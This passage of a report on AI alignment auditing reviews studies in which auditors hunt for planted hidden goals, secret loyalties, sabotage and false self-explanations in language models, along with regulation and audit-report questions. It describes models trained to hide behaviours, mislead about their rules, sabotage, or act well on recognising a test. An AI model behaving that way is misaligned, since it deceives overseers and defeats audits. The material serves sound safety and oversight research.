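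In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an AI agent playing the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

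AuditBench covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard for an audit.

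With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used no internal information, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that did use internal information helped the agent with some models and lowered its success rate on others.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others.

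The table compares auditors with and without internal tools. The AuditBench figures are averages across five tools. RelP, used in *Pando*, is a gradient method that estimates how much each part of the input affected the decision.

| Audited models | Without internal tools | With internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench: behaviour learned from documents, weaker training against confessing | 40.2% | 46.9% |
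| AuditBench: behaviour learned from example chats, weaker training against confessing | About 34% | About 34% |
| AuditBench: learned from documents, stronger training against confessing | Baseline | 3.5 points lower |
| AuditBench: learned from example chats, stronger training against confessing | Baseline | 3.8 points lower |
| *Pando*: no explanation | 75.0% | RelP 79.7%, SAE features 74.9% |
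| *Pando*: misleading explanation | 75.0% | RelP 78.7%, SAE features 74.9% |
| *Pando*: truthful explanation | 81.8%, using the explanation | RelP 79.4%, SAE features 72.0% |

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions already seen, and V is the model's own explanation. The quantity I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If V truthfully states the model's decision rule, I is zero because the tool adds no information about Y. An experiment that never asks the model for an explanation may therefore credit a tool with information that one question to the model would have produced.

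RelP's advantage came from identifying which facts mattered. When the auditor had no explanations from the model, RelP raised the auditor's F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. SAE features and the other internal tools mostly showed which facts were in the input, and very little about whether the model used them. But even RelP's gain looks modest, because a simple program with no internal access scored 78.5% on the models with misleading explanations, almost the same as RelP. The program knew only that the rule was a decision tree, though real auditors don't know the form of the rule in advance.

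All of these faults were artificial. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily tools can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained it in, so success in one game may not carry over to another. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. The parameter names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it, since it made the error only once in 30 replies after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

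Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits and asked an AI auditor to predict which ones would change the behaviour. Activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), natural-language autoencoders and SAEs all failed to improve its predictions. The auditor used the tools, but their misleading outputs offset the helpful ones. The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers did not let the auditor patch or steer, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. The result is therefore evidence only against methods that read activations, since the study did not test methods that change them.

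Methods that examine a model's internals have had successes too. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three odd objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand, in models from Mistral and Qwen. The method looked for features in the part of the activations that features shared with other models could not explain. Suppressing the features it found cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero and left the control answers unaffected. But the search used prompts already known to trigger each objective, which an outside auditor would first have to find.

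Audits work better on easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide what they were doing, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

These detection rates affect how much comfort a clean audit should give. Suppose 20% of comparable models have a hidden fault, and the audit never flags a sound model. If it detects a share d of the faults, the chance that a model with a clean report is still faulty is

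0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

With d = 58%, the best overall rate in AuditBench, a clean report lowers the risk from 20% to about 10%. On the hardest group of models, the average rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean report would leave a risk of about 16%.

For now, an auditor with a limited budget should start with many varied queries. This requires more access than a consumer app allows, because AuditBench's best tools force the first words of a reply or drop the chat format. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles gave auditing agents no clear gains, but internal access is more useful once the auditor has a specific failure to explain, since only patching or a similar test can show which computation produced it. Internal access may also reveal whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports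 signs of such recognition in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them, so a much higher rate during an audit would be a reason to distrust the results.

### Oxford's proposal for automated audits

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a plan to let doctors and other experts audit a model without knowing how it works. Its eight research questions cover how to form hypotheses about a model's answer, locate the components responsible, test the hypotheses, explain the result in the expert's own terms, correct the fault, verify the correction, detect hallucinations and keep the system robust. Barez calls this a proposal, and Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez* also describes a system still to be built.

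In the main example, a family doctor asks which factors influenced a model's advice on surgery. An "investigator" model reads the activations and answers that heart disease and age mattered most, but that hair colour also played a part. The doctor objects to hair colour, so an agent adjusts the model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. The agent then verifies the repair by asking the investigator the same question again.

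That check is too weak on its own, because training may have hidden hair colour from the investigator without removing its effect. A better test would be to change the hair colour in a patient's record and ask for a new recommendation. Barez plans tests of this kind for explanations, and also plans to judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, which is a much better standard than user satisfaction. An explanation that leads experts to trust a wrong answer would count as a failure.

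Another of the plan's examples shows the danger of permanent corrections. A patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. In the plan's hypothetical explanation, the model gave the flight too little attention and so missed the more likely answer, jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. A permanent change towards "jet lag" would make the model falsely reassure every later patient with the same symptoms, which is an error an audit is supposed to catch.

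### Explanations as a safeguard

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can follow from the start, rather than explain opaque ones after the fact. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model's decisions 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models are less accurate, particularly for data that already come as meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure.

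Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap may highlight part of a chest X-ray, but the doctor still has to guess what the model responded to there, and will tend to assume it was something medically sensible. The three researchers preferred thorough validation, including tests on data from elsewhere, and warned against making explanations a condition for clinical use.

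The usual reply is that partial evidence is better than none. ARI doesn't expect a complete account of the most advanced models but calls even partial insight "invaluable". Orgad and colleagues add that partial insights can rule out hypotheses and guide the design of solutions.

This reply is right for debugging, because an engineer can test an explanation and discard it if it is wrong. A patient or a busy doctor cannot test the explanation and may simply believe it. The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues is therefore strongest in patient care, and it does not rule out using explanations as leads in an audit.

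### Could an interpretable model replace any of the three?

The satellite classifier is the best candidate. One network could detect fences, runways, radar domes and loading bays, and a short list of published rules could assign a label based on what it detected. An analyst could then see that the system mislabelled a base as a warehouse because it had missed the radar dome. The network would still be opaque, and a person would have to classify sites that fit no rule.

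In the chatbot, a checklist written by doctors could replace only the triage decision, setting how urgent each case is, while a language model still asks the questions and records the answers. The checklist could send every patient with signs of failing breathing to hospital, whatever their tone. But the language model might still record a symptom wrongly or never ask about it. Adding named concepts to the language model is less promising, since most of Steerling-8B's computation appeared to bypass them.

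Nobody has a set of readable rules that can generate a convincing video. The developer could at most build the lesson from approved pictures and templates. That would prevent most unwelcome surprises, but the system would no longer be a video generator in ARI's sense.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there. According to Verma and colleagues, providers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks (Article 9), govern their data (Article 10) and keep technical documentation and logs (Articles 11, 12 and 18). They must also give users adequate information and make human oversight possible (Articles 13 and 14). In certain cases a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state appoints, must check the system. Verma and colleagues note that the Act gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving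 explainability in an audit.

Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body may ask for the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient.

The three systems fall under different parts of the law:

- A health chatbot is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if its maker intends it for emergency triage. A general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use may be neither, though its provider must still make clear that users are talking to an AI.
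- A video generator's provider must mark its output as AI-generated in a form that software can read (Article 50). This would help a teacher recognise a synthetic clip, but it wouldn't keep a caricature out of it.
- A satellite classifier used only for military, defence or national security purposes is outside the Act.

Under the 2024 text, most of the Act's duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The Act's current consolidated text is the best place to check a deadline.

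### US rules

The US has no general counterpart to the EU's law. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 never became law, although Verma and colleagues describe it as enacted. They also report that an executive order of January 2025 directed agencies to review the policies adopted under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required some developers to share test results with the government.

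The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it serves health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that gives a doctor no usable basis for its advice therefore isn't exempt, and neither is a chatbot for patients, even if it gives good explanations.

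That doesn't automatically make a consumer chatbot a medical device. The central legal test is a product's intended use, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. But the FDA can also infer intended use from a product's advertising and the circumstances of its sale, so a disclaimer alone isn't decisive. A chatbot that tells people whether to go to the emergency department is harder to present as a general wellness product than one that suggests exercise.

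In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which, traceability, calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy covers weapon systems, so a classifier that only labels pictures for an analyst would normally fall outside it. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models for that work. Accreditation could reveal a high error rate on military sites, but finding out why one base was mislabelled would take a separate investigation.

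### ARI's recommendations

ARI makes four recommendations to US policymakers:

1. Fund technical institutions that can assess interpretability evidence, and place AI experts across government agencies.
2. Pay for public research into both mechanistic and representation-based methods.
3. Have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a standard format in which companies report what they understand about their models' internals.
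4. Consider tax credits or preference in government purchasing for models with "demonstrable" interpretability.

The auditing experiments most clearly support the first proposal, because the same tool helped with some models and misled the agent on others, and an agency needs experts who can tell these cases apart. A standard report would be useful if it had to include the result of a query-only test for comparison. The financial incentives are riskier because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, so a company could earn a tax credit with worthless explanations. Before offering the incentives, the government would need a test that screens out such explanations.

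### Questions to put to an audit report

1. Which system did the auditors test? The report should give the model version, system prompt, filters and date, and list any changes since.
2. What access did they have, and what did the developer refuse?
3. Who chose the test cases, and could the developer have trained on them?
4. How many times did the auditors run each case, and how high a failure rate could those runs have missed?
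5. Did the tests include the people and places most at risk, such as patients with few medical words or bases in unfamiliar terrain?
6. Would the method have found a known fault? Ask how many planted faults it caught, and how many sound models it wrongly flagged.
7. Did internal tools find anything that a well-designed set of queries, at similar cost, did not?
8. If the report names a cause, did the auditors change that cause in the case that failed, and did the output change as they had predicted?
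9. Who paid for the audit, and could the developer edit the report or stop its publication?
10. What result would have led the auditors to advise against using the system?
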